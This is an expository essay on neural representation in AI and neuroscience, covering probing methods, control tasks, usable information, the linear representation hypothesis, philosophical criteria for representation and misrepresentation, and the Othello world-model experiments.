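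One response is to require that a state keep relevant information and discard the rest. Kalburge and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks*, tested this idea on networks that must combine uncertain evidence. Orhan and Ma had suggested earlier that such networks come to represent probabilities without being trained to. Kalburge and colleagues object that the probabilities may be decodable only because the network has copied its inputs.

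An example shows what a network should be able to ignore. Suppose that two instruments measure the position of the same object. One gives 10 with a variance of 1, and the other gives 16 with a variance of 2. The best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

(10/1 + 16/2)/(1/1 + 1/2) = 18/1.5 = 12,

with a variance of 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Now suppose the first gives 8 with a variance of 2 and the second gives 14 with a variance of 1. The estimate is again 12, with the same variance. Someone who only wants to know where the object is can treat the two cases alike, even though all four readings differ. The probabilities that remain after one has taken the evidence into account are called the *posterior*. A state that kept only the posterior would be the same in both cases.

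Kalburge and colleagues' networks received input from two groups of 50 simulated neurons. The neurons fired randomly at rates that depended on a hidden quantity, and each group had a *gain* that made all its neurons fire more or less strongly. A higher gain made the evidence more reliable but gave no other information about the quantity. In one task, both groups responded to the same quantity, which the network had to estimate. In the other, each group responded to a different quantity, and the network had to estimate their sum. Each network had a single hidden layer of 200 units.

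They also built two networks for comparison. The hidden layer of one copied the inputs, and that of the other held a compact code that theorists of the brain had proposed for the posterior. They then trained probes to recover the posterior from each network's hidden layer, and separate, powerful decoders to recover the original inputs. For a network that had really extracted the posterior, the probes should have scored high and the decoders low.

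The posterior could be decoded from the trained networks, as Orhan and Ma had found, but so could most of the inputs. None of the networks compressed the information nearly as well as the compact code, and most resembled the one that copied the inputs. On the task with the sum, some networks that started with small weights began to discard information early in training, but went back to keeping it as their posteriors became easier to decode. The networks also didn't generalise reliably. After training on the two lowest gains and testing on higher ones, they didn't consistently beat a simple strategy that ignores changes in uncertainty.

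The copying network is the most valuable part of the design because it shows how well a probe can do when a layer has computed nothing. Without it, a high score for decoding the posterior would seem to show that the layer had computed the posterior. I am less convinced that a state must discard the inputs before it can represent the posterior. These networks had 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, so they had room to keep everything, and their training rewarded accurate estimates but never compression. They kept the inputs partly because they had little reason to discard them.

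The requirement is also hard to apply to language models. What counts as irrelevant depends on the task, and a language model's task is to predict whatever comes next. The next sentence of a prompt might be a request to repeat the first one word for word, which would make every comma relevant. By the injectivity theorem, the last state of a typical language model retains enough information to identify the entire prompt. If a state had to discard the rest of the input to represent something, this last state would represent only the prompt as a whole.

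One could apply the requirement to a part of the state instead. Suppose we add to the toy layer a third unit that passes on the upper temperature, *u*. The whole layer now retains both readings, but *p* and *q* together still depend only on the difference between the readings, so that part of the layer discards what it must to meet the requirement. But it is hard to say which parts count, because one can divide a vector along any directions.

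A weather office's own records would raise no such puzzle. If Fry had printed the hourly averages at the bottom of a sheet listing every reading, the sheet would have given the averages without discarding anything. A sheet with only the readings determines the same averages, but someone would have to calculate them.

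## Information that is present and information that is easy to use

Hourly averages printed below the readings add no information, but they save the reader some arithmetic. The neuroscientist David Marr included this kind of difference in his definition of a representation. In *Vision* (1982), he defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain kinds of information explicit, along with an account of how the system does this.

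### Numerals and diagrams

Marr used "formal system" to mean only a set of symbols with rules for putting them together. The Arabic numeral system breaks a number into multiples of powers of ten and writes the multiples in order, so thirty-seven becomes 37. The binary system does the same with powers of two, so thirty-seven, which is 32 + 4 + 1, becomes 100101. Marr called the whole system the representation and 37 a *description* of the number in that system, though most people would call 37 itself a representation.

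| | Arabic | Binary | Roman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-seven | 37 | 100101 | XXXVII |
| One thousand | 1000 | 1111101000 | M |
| One thousand and twenty-four | 1024 | 10000000000 | MXXIV |

In Arabic numerals, a power of ten is a 1 followed by zeros, so 1,000 is easy to recognize as one. In binary, the same pattern marks powers of two, so 1,024 is easy to recognize as a power of two, but 1,000 is hard to recognize as a power of ten. Both systems specify each number completely, but they make different properties easy to see. Marr argued that any system makes some information explicit and leaves the rest in the background, where it may be hard to recover.

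The choice of numeral system also affects what one can do with a number. Multiplying 37 by ten means adding a zero, but XXXVII becomes CCCLXX, which shares only the letter X with the original. Nemati (2013), in *What the hell is representation?*, compares 42 × 133 with XLII × CXXXIII and finds it unclear how the second multiplication works. Marr thought even addition was hard with Roman numerals, but this seems overstated. One can add XII to XXXVI by pooling the letters into XXXXVIII, then replacing XXXX with XL to get XLVIII. He also blamed the numerals for Rome's failure to develop mathematics as "earlier" Arabic cultures had, but those cultures flourished centuries after Rome.

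Engineers had to make the same choice, because electronic circuits suit binary but people want to type and read decimal numbers. According to Marr, the general-purpose computers of his time converted numbers to binary and back, while pocket calculators and most business computers worked in decimal throughout, which made their circuits less efficient.

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from what is explicit in one is also quick and easy to draw from what is explicit in the other. The decimal numeral 37 and the binary numeral 100101 are informationally but not computationally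 equivalent.

In *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, Waszek (2023) recounts one of Simon's examples, in which a line joins the midpoints of the two long sides of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. The description determines whether the line crosses the rectangle's diagonal, but the answer is much easier to see in a drawing. Larkin and Simon explain such advantages partly by the amount of searching required. In a list of sentences about pulleys and ropes, two facts about the same pulley may be far apart, and a reader may have to go through the whole list to find them. A diagram puts them in the same place. Similarly, a peak in a set of measurements is obvious on a graph but not in a table of coordinates.

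### Linear decodability

The pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a dog, but no simple reader can tell from them. Moving the dog slightly to the left may change nearly every pixel, while replacing it with a cat in the same pose may change only a few. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* uses the term *object manifold* for all the patterns of activity that one object produces as its position, lighting and background vary. If each manifold is pictured as a crumpled sheet in the space of possible activity, the sheets for different objects are tangled together in the pixels and in the signals from the retina. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* describes how later visual areas reformat the signals until, in the inferior temporal cortex, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can tell objects apart.

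A property that one can read off in this way is *linearly decodable*. For a yes-or-no property, the reader computes a weighted sum, adds a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Many properties are out of reach for such a reader. Suppose that the toy layer's two readings, *u* and *l*, can only be 0 or 1, and that the question is whether they differ. The reader computes

*au* + *bl* + *c*

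and has to choose *a*, *b* and *c*. To say "yes" to (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs *a* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *c* > 0, so *a* + *b* + 2*c* must be positive. To say "no" to (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs *c* ≤ 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 0, so *a* + *b* + 2*c* must not be positive. No choice of numbers satisfies both conditions.

The toy layer makes the problem trivial. Its units are *p* = max(0, *u* − *l*) and *q* = max(0, *l* − *u*), so *p* + *q* is 1 when the readings differ and 0 when they don't. The layer makes the difference explicit but loses some information, since nobody can tell from *p* and *q* whether two equal readings were both 0 or both 1.

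Researchers treat linear decodability as a mark of explicitness partly because a linear reader serves as a model of the next layer or brain area. A linear reader can also do little computation of its own, so its success is better evidence about the state than a more complicated reader's would be. And it works only if the information stays readable when everything else changes, because a single set of weights has to detect the dog in sunlight and in shade, on the left and on the right.

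The amount of information neurons carry and how easily it can be decoded can change separately, so experimenters measure both. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* calculated how much information single neurons carried about an object's identity across different views, then tested how well linear decoders could extract it. Linear separability increased from the first visual area of the rat's cortex to a later one. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* reports that linear decoders could already partly distinguish animals from other things, and large objects from small ones, using neurons in the early and middle stages of monkeys' visual systems. These categories tend to correlate with simpler visual features that those stages encode.

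### What a successful probe proves

A probe more powerful than a linear reader may itself compute the property. Given the pair (*u*, *l*), a probe with its own copy of the toy layer would report perfectly whether the readings differ, even though nothing before the probe had compared them. *Invariant visual object recognition* similarly argues that putting a powerful decoder after a model of the brain doesn't show that the model's neurons recognise an object from different angles.

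Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe contributes. They worked with ELMo, a language model of the time that gives every word in a sentence a vector. The real task was to read each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, off its vector. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always get the tag for a past-tense verb. Nothing about English could help with this, so a probe could only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined

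selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe did only slightly better on the real task and had a huge capacity for memorising, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. This is not very surprising, because a linear probe reading a vector with a thousand entries can fit any yes-or-no labels for a thousand and one words, unless their vectors are arranged in some special way.

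Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that has memorized a tag for each word.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a probe learning the task and the vectors encoding the answer. If probing means estimating how much information a vector *R* carries about a linguistic property *T*, they argue, weak probes just give worse estimates. A probe's average penalty for its predictions can't be lower than *H*[*T* | *R*], the uncertainty about *T* that remains once *R* is known. Subtracting the penalty from the initial uncertainty, *H*[*T*], therefore gives a lower bound on the information,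 and the best probe gives the tightest bound.

Pimentel and colleagues also argued that because a network computes its vectors from the sentence alone, the data-processing inequality means the vectors can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence also produces different vectors, they contain exactly as much. Measuring how much information about grammar a layer holds then tells us about English rather than the layer. They concluded that researchers need a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

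They could measure how much information context adds. Context shows, for example, that "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". They compared vectors that depend only on the word with those of BERT, a language model that uses the whole sentence. BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, BERT's estimate was higher in every language tested, but by at most 12 percent. A word's part of speech is usually clear without context, so the popular test of predicting it is rather uninformative.

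### Usable information

In the same year, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, supplied a definition that takes the reader into account. Their motivating example is an intercepted message in code. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but an opponent who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore begin by choosing a family *V* of readers, such as all linear ones. The information about *Y* that this family can get from *X* is

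*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

Here *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average penalty, in bits, that any reader in the family can achieve when predicting *Y* from *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest that any of them can achieve without seeing *X*. If *V* contains every possible reader, the result is ordinary mutual information.

Take the two readings again, with all four combinations equally likely, and let *Y* be whether they differ. Guessing blindly costs one bit. The best linear reader of (*u*, *l*) can do no better than guess, so it gets nothing, while a linear reader of (*p*, *q*) gets everything:

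| | The readings, (*u*, *l*) | The layer, (*p*, *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the readings | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Information about whether they differ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, usable by linear readers | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The bottom row rises even though the layer has added no information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because processing can make existing information more usable without creating any. The definition gives a precise sense in which a reader can learn more from a network's later layers than from its input. How much can be learned also depends on the observer, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, since a different family would give a different bottom row.

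### How researchers check probes now

Recent papers still use control tasks. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) defends its linear probes of models that handle both images and text by showing that the probes do badly on random labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual test a random answer from A to D and trained probes at two positions in such models. At the position where the model produces its answer, the probes scored more than 25 percentage points higher on the real answers than on the random ones. Where the model feeds a vector back to itself, the advantage was always below 10 points, which the paper takes as a sign that the vector contains nothing specific to the answer.

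*Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated its control with ten different shufflings of the labels and three separately trained models. One task was parity, which the check-digit machine also computes. Real probes were right at least 99.97 percent of the time, while the control probes averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, which is about chance. The paper also tried a probe with a hidden layer. It recovered nothing more in the models where a linear probe had done badly, so the result was not just a consequence of using linear probes.

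Random labels can't catch every mistake, however. *Excess Separability* (2026) is about detecting whether a model saw the questions of a public test during training. Seen and unseen questions might also differ in style, and a probe could pick up on that instead. The paper therefore requires a second control, the best classifier one can build from the surface differences alone. It adds that a failed linear probe is only weak evidence that a property is absent, because the property may be present in another form or at another layer.

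A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the property. Some probes that seem to detect whether a model is reading a true statement fail when the statements contain "not". For this reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to a probe's performance on unfamiliar kinds of material than on material like its training examples.

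*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, overstates the case when it says that high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, not how much it can compute. A probe with two hidden units could compute whether *u* and *l* differ, but it would have very little room to memorise thousands of random tags. Its selectivity would be high even though it had done the comparison itself. *Before the Choice* (2026) is more careful. It accepts that a model's activations contain no information beyond what is in the full input, and proposes to study how the model organises and uses that information. It therefore defines what it is looking for partly by comparison with what one can reconstruct from the input.

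### Strong and weak signals

Even when two properties are equally easy to read, one may be far more prominent. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which researchers trained a simple network to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a list of 0s and 1s. One question was easy, since a weighted sum of the inputs gives the answer, and the other was highly non-linear. The network learned both perfectly, including on lists it had never seen.

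In the last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50 percent of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5 percent, although the network computed both answers as weighted sums of those activations. Most units responded to the easy property, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one.

Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple properties first, and whatever they learn first accounts for more of the variation. Training on the hard property beforehand narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a non-linear property in more ways than a linear one. To work out whether two inputs differ, for example, it can draw its internal boundaries in several places, and each choice discards different information. The signal may then be spread over many directions that vary differently. A property's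 frequency in the data or position in a sequence can produce similar biases.

These differences can mislead anyone who treats variation as a measure of importance. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, showed clear clusters for the easy property and hardly any trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks were also misleading. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Networks trained on several hard properties looked less like one another than like networks trained on several easy ones, even though the networks trained on easy properties couldn't do the hard tasks at all. So when two models, or a model and a brain, have similar activations, the similarity may reflect only the simple properties.

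The hard property was still linearly decodable from the last layer, so a probe would have detected it. But a researcher has to know what to look for before training a probe, and Lampinen and colleagues are mainly concerned with how researchers find candidate properties.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers suspect that language models represent most meaningful properties linearly. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*, and Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, found that people used it for at least three different claims:

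- The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so one direction corresponds to sex.
- A linear probe can predict a property, such as whether the model's output will be in English or French.
- Adding a certain vector to the activations changes one property of the output and leaves the others alone.

None of these obviously implies the others. Veitch connected them through the last step of a language model, in which the model compares its final vector *h* with a vector *g* for every word in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products, which is written *h* · *g*, and the probability of each word is proportional to the exponential of its total. It follows that

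log(P("queen") / P("king")) = *h* · (*g*queen − *g*king).

The difference between two word vectors is automatically a linear probe for the model's choice between those words. A researcher can also change the output by adding a vector, but that vector belongs to the other space, that of *h*. The two kinds of direction match if the researcher measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, are at right angles. The usual way of measuring angles generally doesn't do this, so the researcher has to choose one that does.

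The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent many properties as directions. A lot of evidence supports this, including results from probes and from vectors that reliably change what a model writes. The strong form is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, so that a long enough list of them would describe the network completely. Finding more examples does little to support the strong form, especially when the search tools can only find directions.

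The hypothesis also has apparent counterexamples. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which makes sense because Monday follows Sunday. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction stands for the day. Defenders of the hypothesis can allow a representation to occupy a plane instead of a line, but if they allow every new shape, the hypothesis no longer predicts much.

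A deeper objection is that a system can know something without having any state that stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Suppose a chess program looked up an explicit rule every time it moved a knight. Some other part of it would have to apply the rule, and if that part also needed a rule, the process would never end. Some part must eventually act correctly without looking up a rule. In the toy layer, the lamp goes on when the lower air is more than two degrees warmer, but none of the activations represents the number two, because the threshold is built into the next stage.

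The strong form could be true even if some directions didn't correspond to concepts that humans would recognise, though people often assume that they all do. For example, a network might count how many times it had repeated some internal step and store the count along a single direction. Nobody would discover what that direction represented by looking at which texts made the count large.

### Easy for which reader?

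Larkin and Simon admitted that "easily" and "quickly" are not precise terms, because they depend on what the reader can do. They observed that Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same language, but readers used to the Cyrillic alphabet had great trouble with newspapers in the Roman one, and vice versa. A chess expert sees at a glance that a column of squares is open, while a beginner sees only separate empty squares. Waszek concludes that Simon's approach compares representations only together with a particular way of using them.

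Once we fix the family of readers, the amount of information they can use is as definite as mutual information. Restricting the readers also reveals structure in the state that mutual information doesn't measure. Any reversible scrambling of a layer leaves its mutual information with the input unchanged. Linear decodability survives rotating or stretching the layer, because a linear reader can adjust its weights to compensate, but other kinds of scrambling can destroy it. Some information is hard to extract for every reader anyone knows how to build, such as the prime factors of a 600-digit number in a prompt.

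The choice of family still depends on whether the claim is about what a researcher can extract from the state or what the rest of the network can use, and these can differ completely. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without decoding them. Someone who inspected the computer's memory without the key could not read the numbers, even though the computer was using them throughout.

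## Whether the system uses the state, and whether the state can be wrong

A researcher can read a property from a layer without knowing whether later layers use it or whether the layer can be wrong about it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed ways to test both.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding starts with a system that performs a task, *D*, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. For an input *s*, some layer computes the activation vector *h*(*s*), and *h*(*D*) is the collection of vectors that all the inputs in *D* produce. Let *Z* be a property of the inputs, such as whether a sentence has a singular or a plural subject. Then *h*(*D*) represents *Z* if it meets three criteria:

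1. *Information*: *h*(*D*) bears information about *Z*.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform *D*.
3. *Misrepresentation*: at least in principle, *h*(*s*) could misrepresent *Z* for an input *s* in *D*.

She calls these building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition, because philosophers disagree about the details.

The test for information is whether a probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on. To test for use, a researcher changes *h*(*s*) so that probes predict *Z* with less certainty, while probes for other properties give nearly the same readings. If the system uses the information, its output should get worse in the way expected from losing information about *Z*. Suppose a language model has to continue "The man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the change makes these 50 percent each,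 the model was using the information that the subject is singular. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output may be worse, but this is no evidence that it was using that information, since "was" is also singular.

Nobody knows how the later layers read the vector, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the change to work on every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. In practice, a researcher can only train several and treat them as a sample. In one popular method, researchers train a linear probe, delete from the vector whatever that probe reads, and repeat until linear probes fail. Harding points out that a non-linear probe can sometimes still find the property afterwards, and that the deletions may damage information about other properties.

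Her test for misrepresentation checks whether correcting a vector improves the model's judgment. For example, BERT, trained to judge grammar, might wrongly reject "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher might suspect that its vector for "waltzes" encodes a verb. She changes the vector until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original vector misrepresented the word. An interchange intervention is less suitable here because it copies in a vector from another sentence and assumes that the model represented that sentence correctly.

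Sometimes no intervention can change one property without changing another. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which of the two properties the vector represents.

### Yetman's objections

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) offers four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances wouldn't disrupt it. Yetman leaves out any reference to a particular task or to the possibility of error, and thinks Harding was wrong to include them.

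The objection to defining representation relative to a task is that it makes explanations too narrow. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also between any other two points in the city. If we say only that the map represents the streets relative to the first journey, we can't use that to explain how it helps with the others.

Harding could reply that a task can be as broad as we like. "Getting from any point in Toronto to any other" and predicting text of every kind are both tasks. A researcher can also test a state on several tasks and make a general claim if it passes on all of them. Making claims relative to a task then limits them to what the experiments have established. This makes them somewhat less general, as Yetman says, but the alternative is to assume that a state the system uses for one purpose is available for others, which needs its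 own evidence.

Yetman's second objection is that a representation can be correct without leading to success and incorrect without leading to failure. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is right about them and wrong about everything else. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so the possibility of misrepresentation needn't be a criterion for representation. Yetman adds in a footnote that knowledge is a representational state but can never be false.

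These examples count against simply equating truth with success. They are less damaging to the third criterion, which requires only that error be possible. Both map examples depend on the maps being right or wrong, since the highway map is wrong about the other streets and the upside-down map is right. A person's belief that it is raining counts as knowledge only when it is true, but the same kind of belief could have been false.

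Harding's test is more vulnerable than her criterion because it can miss errors that don't affect the task being studied. Correcting a map's side streets would not help a driver who stays on the highways, so the test would reveal no error on that task. Harding allows for this when she says that misrepresentation typically, though not always, makes performance worse. But a researcher who studied only highway driving could not discover the mistake.

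### Horses and cows at night

Suppose a neuron fires when an animal sees a horse, and one night it fires at a cow in a dark field. The neuron may have wrongly signalled a horse, or rightly signalled "a horse or a cow at night". If it reliably fires in both cases, the second description fits the correlation perfectly. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. It also arises when an animal takes a twig for a snake.

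Philosophers want an account on which the neuron can be wrong, partly because information alone, such as the information carried by a leaf's greenness, can't be false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) instead ties representation to what something is *meant* to represent. Error also helps explain behaviour. If the animal trots over to the cow expecting company, we can say it took the cow for a horse. Saying that it correctly detected "a horse or a cow at night" doesn't explain why it expected company.

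One way to explain why responding to the cow is an error is to look at the state's history. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state's content is the information it carried while the animal was learning to use it. If the animal learned from horses in daylight, a later response to a cow at night is a mistake. Jerry Fodor objected that a cow at night would have triggered the neuron during the learning period too, had one come along, so the state only ever carried the information that there was either a horse or a cow at night. In later work Dretske relied more on function. He argued that a state acquires the function of indicating horses when learning gives it control over behaviour *because* it indicates them.

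Ruth Millikan gives evolution a similar role. A heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. A heart that has stopped still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, if acting on the neuron's signal helped the animal's ancestors because there was usually a horse in front of them, the signal means "horse", and it is false when a cow triggers it.

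Perhaps no ancestor ever saw a cow at night, so selection never penalized the mistake. Millikan can answer that selection needn't have tested every case, because what matters is which condition made the behaviour useful, and the presence of a cow never did. Other theories of this kind are based on how the state is produced rather than how the animal uses it. Harding notes that followers of Karen Neander would usually deny that unfavourable conditions, such as darkness, cause misrepresentation when the detector works normally.

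Nicholas Shea's theory combines function with the details of processing. An internal state stands in an *exploitable relation* to the world, which may be a correlation or a correspondence between structures. The system processes such states to perform a function that evolution or learning has stabilised. The state's content comes from the relation that helps explain how the system performs that function. If the neuron guides the animal to its herd, its correlation with horses explains the success. If it only helps the animal avoid bumping into large objects, its correlation with large objects explains the success equally well, so responding to a cow is not a mistake.

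Some interpretability researchers prefer to ask what a state leads a system to expect. Suppose someone is about to shine a torch on the animal in the field, which is a cow. If an observer's state leads him to expect a plain brown coat, the state is wrong. If it leads him to give brown fur and black-and-white patches equal odds, it means "horse or cow at night" and is accurate. This approach does not rely on history, and it suits neural networks because a researcher can activate a state and see what the network predicts. However, an expectation of brown fur is also a representation, so its content needs explaining too. For a network that predicts the next word or video frame, the explanation can end with the network's output, which researchers can compare with what actually came next.

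The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that there is a deep fact to find. On her view, a theory of the brain explains a capacity by identifying the mathematical function that some part of the brain computes. Calling that part a horse detector is a gloss that scientists choose because it connects the computation to the behaviour they want to explain. Andrew Richmond likewise thinks one can understand how representational explanations work in neuroscience without first defining neural representation. A student of herd behaviour might then call the night-time firing an error, while a student of vision calls it a normal response to a dark four-legged outline, and neither would need to correct the other.

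This explains scientific practice well, but it is less useful for repairing a faulty system. An engineer whose image classifier mistakes cows for horses needs to know whether the error arises in the detector or in how later layers use its output. Harding's correction test addresses that question, but only once someone has decided what the correct label is.

### What a trained network is for

Accounts based on function need a counterpart to evolution. For a neural network, the obvious candidate is training, which keeps changes to the weights that improve a score. Training is more definite than natural selection because one can usually write the score down. But the score depends only on cases that arose in training. If a classifier's training photographs included no cows at night, a detector for horses would have scored exactly the same as a detector for anything that is either a horse or a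 cow at night. One could say that the photographs were labelled "horse" because people meant horses, but then the detector's function depends partly on the designers' intentions.

The function of a language model is harder to determine. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the 1922 record temperature at El Azizia with "58 °C". That figure is probably off by seven degrees, so it is probably a wrong answer if the model's function is to tell people about the weather, but it may be the best possible answer if its function is to predict what people write. Developers usually train such a model first to predict text and then, with a different objective, to behave as they want. Harding observes that this complicates the question of function, and that it is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count in determining it. The tasks that researchers want to explain may be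 ones that nobody trained the model to do.

She avoids the problem by stipulating the task. This works for experiments, but it implies that a new user could change what a state represents without changing the network. For example, someone who used a translation model to detect plagiarism would be judging the same activations by a new standard. It seems better to say that the user has set a new standard only for the outputs, because the later layers still use those activations in the way training shaped them to.

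Others assign a function to the whole model. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed, and that it doesn't directly represent the world or the structure of language. People mostly use the model to generate fictitious members of that class. On this view, "58 °C" is wrong only if it isn't the kind of text the makers wanted. But Ruyant is discussing models as scientists use them, and the makers' wishes may not determine what one direction in a middle layer represents.

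Interpretability researchers have begun to adopt the philosophers' stricter vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a version of Harding's three criteria to specify which activations count as representations. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) follows Dretske in separating information from representation, and requires that a system's operations be sensitive to what a state is about, not merely to its position in a statistical space. This is a demanding version of the use criterion, and it isn't obvious how an experiment could distinguish the two kinds of sensitivity.

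### A network that learned Othello

A small network trained on the board game Othello has become the standard test case. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips every enemy disc caught in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves such as "E6, F4" to predict a legal next move. It had 60 possible tokens, one for each square on which a player can move, and never received the rules or a picture of the board. The main training games consisted of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn.

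At its best, the network chose legal moves 99.99 percent of the time. Li and colleagues then trained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible sequences, and it still chose legal moves 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary games. Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the network had not simply memorized a table of positions and replies.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from its activations. Linear probes did badly, while probes with a hidden layer did well. The probes, rather than the network, might therefore have computed the board state, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still mentions.

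Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) and found that linear probes worked when they classified discs as "mine" or "yours". Li's probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. The network predicts moves for both players under the same rule, so what matters is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The earlier linear probes failed because a disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. A linear probe can't compute that combination from its two parts, just as it couldn't tell whether two readings in the toy layer differed.

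| How the probe describes a square | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty (2022) | 76–79% | 88–98% |
| Mine, theirs or empty (2026) | 99% | about the same |

The second row comes from *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which also compared the probes with a baseline, a board that records who played on each square but never flips a disc. Much of that board is still correct, so the paper measured how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score the probes closed. With "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe closed 92 percent of it, so the network does carry the results of the flips. The probes had only about 4,700 training positions for each square, so better-trained ones might do slightly better.

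The network easily meets the liberal criterion, since a researcher can use its activations to answer questions about the board. Strict reconstruction is harder, because a probe that is right about 99 percent of squares, with independent errors, gets all 64 right in only about 53 percent of positions. One also cannot recover the order of moves from the board, because different orders can lead to the same position. This loss is expected even in an ideal world model, which *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes as a homomorphism. A homomorphism may merge different histories as long as it preserves the effects of each move.

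The form is also fairly secure against the triviality arguments, because the board can be recovered with one fixed linear map, even in games the probe never saw, whereas Putnam's mapping for the rock needed a new entry at every step. Nor does the form depend on what a board is made of, since no physical board was involved at any stage, only lists of moves from which one can work out a board.

#### Changing the board inside the network

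Evidence that the network uses the board comes from interventions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the idea with an animal outside your window that calls out legal moves in your game. On the ground you find two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board. The match could be a coincidence or a by-product of listening to the game. But if you replace one seed and the animal's next call is legal for the altered grid instead of the real board, the animal must be consulting the seeds.

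Li and colleagues did this to the network. They changed its activations until the probes read one disc differently, leaving the list of moves alone, and its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. The "mine" and "yours" description made the procedure much simpler. One only has to add a multiple of the probe's own weight vector,

*h* → *h* + γ*w*,

where *w* is the direction for, say, "this disc is mine", and γ sets the size of the change.

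Choosing where to make the change is harder. Li and colleagues altered several layers, although altering one also had some effect. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the layers to people sharing a sheet of scratch paper, because they build up the board gradually and use it as they go. An observer can read the board at a single layer, but if she changes it only there, later layers may keep adding to it from other information. Harding had raised a similar worry about early layers, where backup mechanisms can hide the effect of an intervention.

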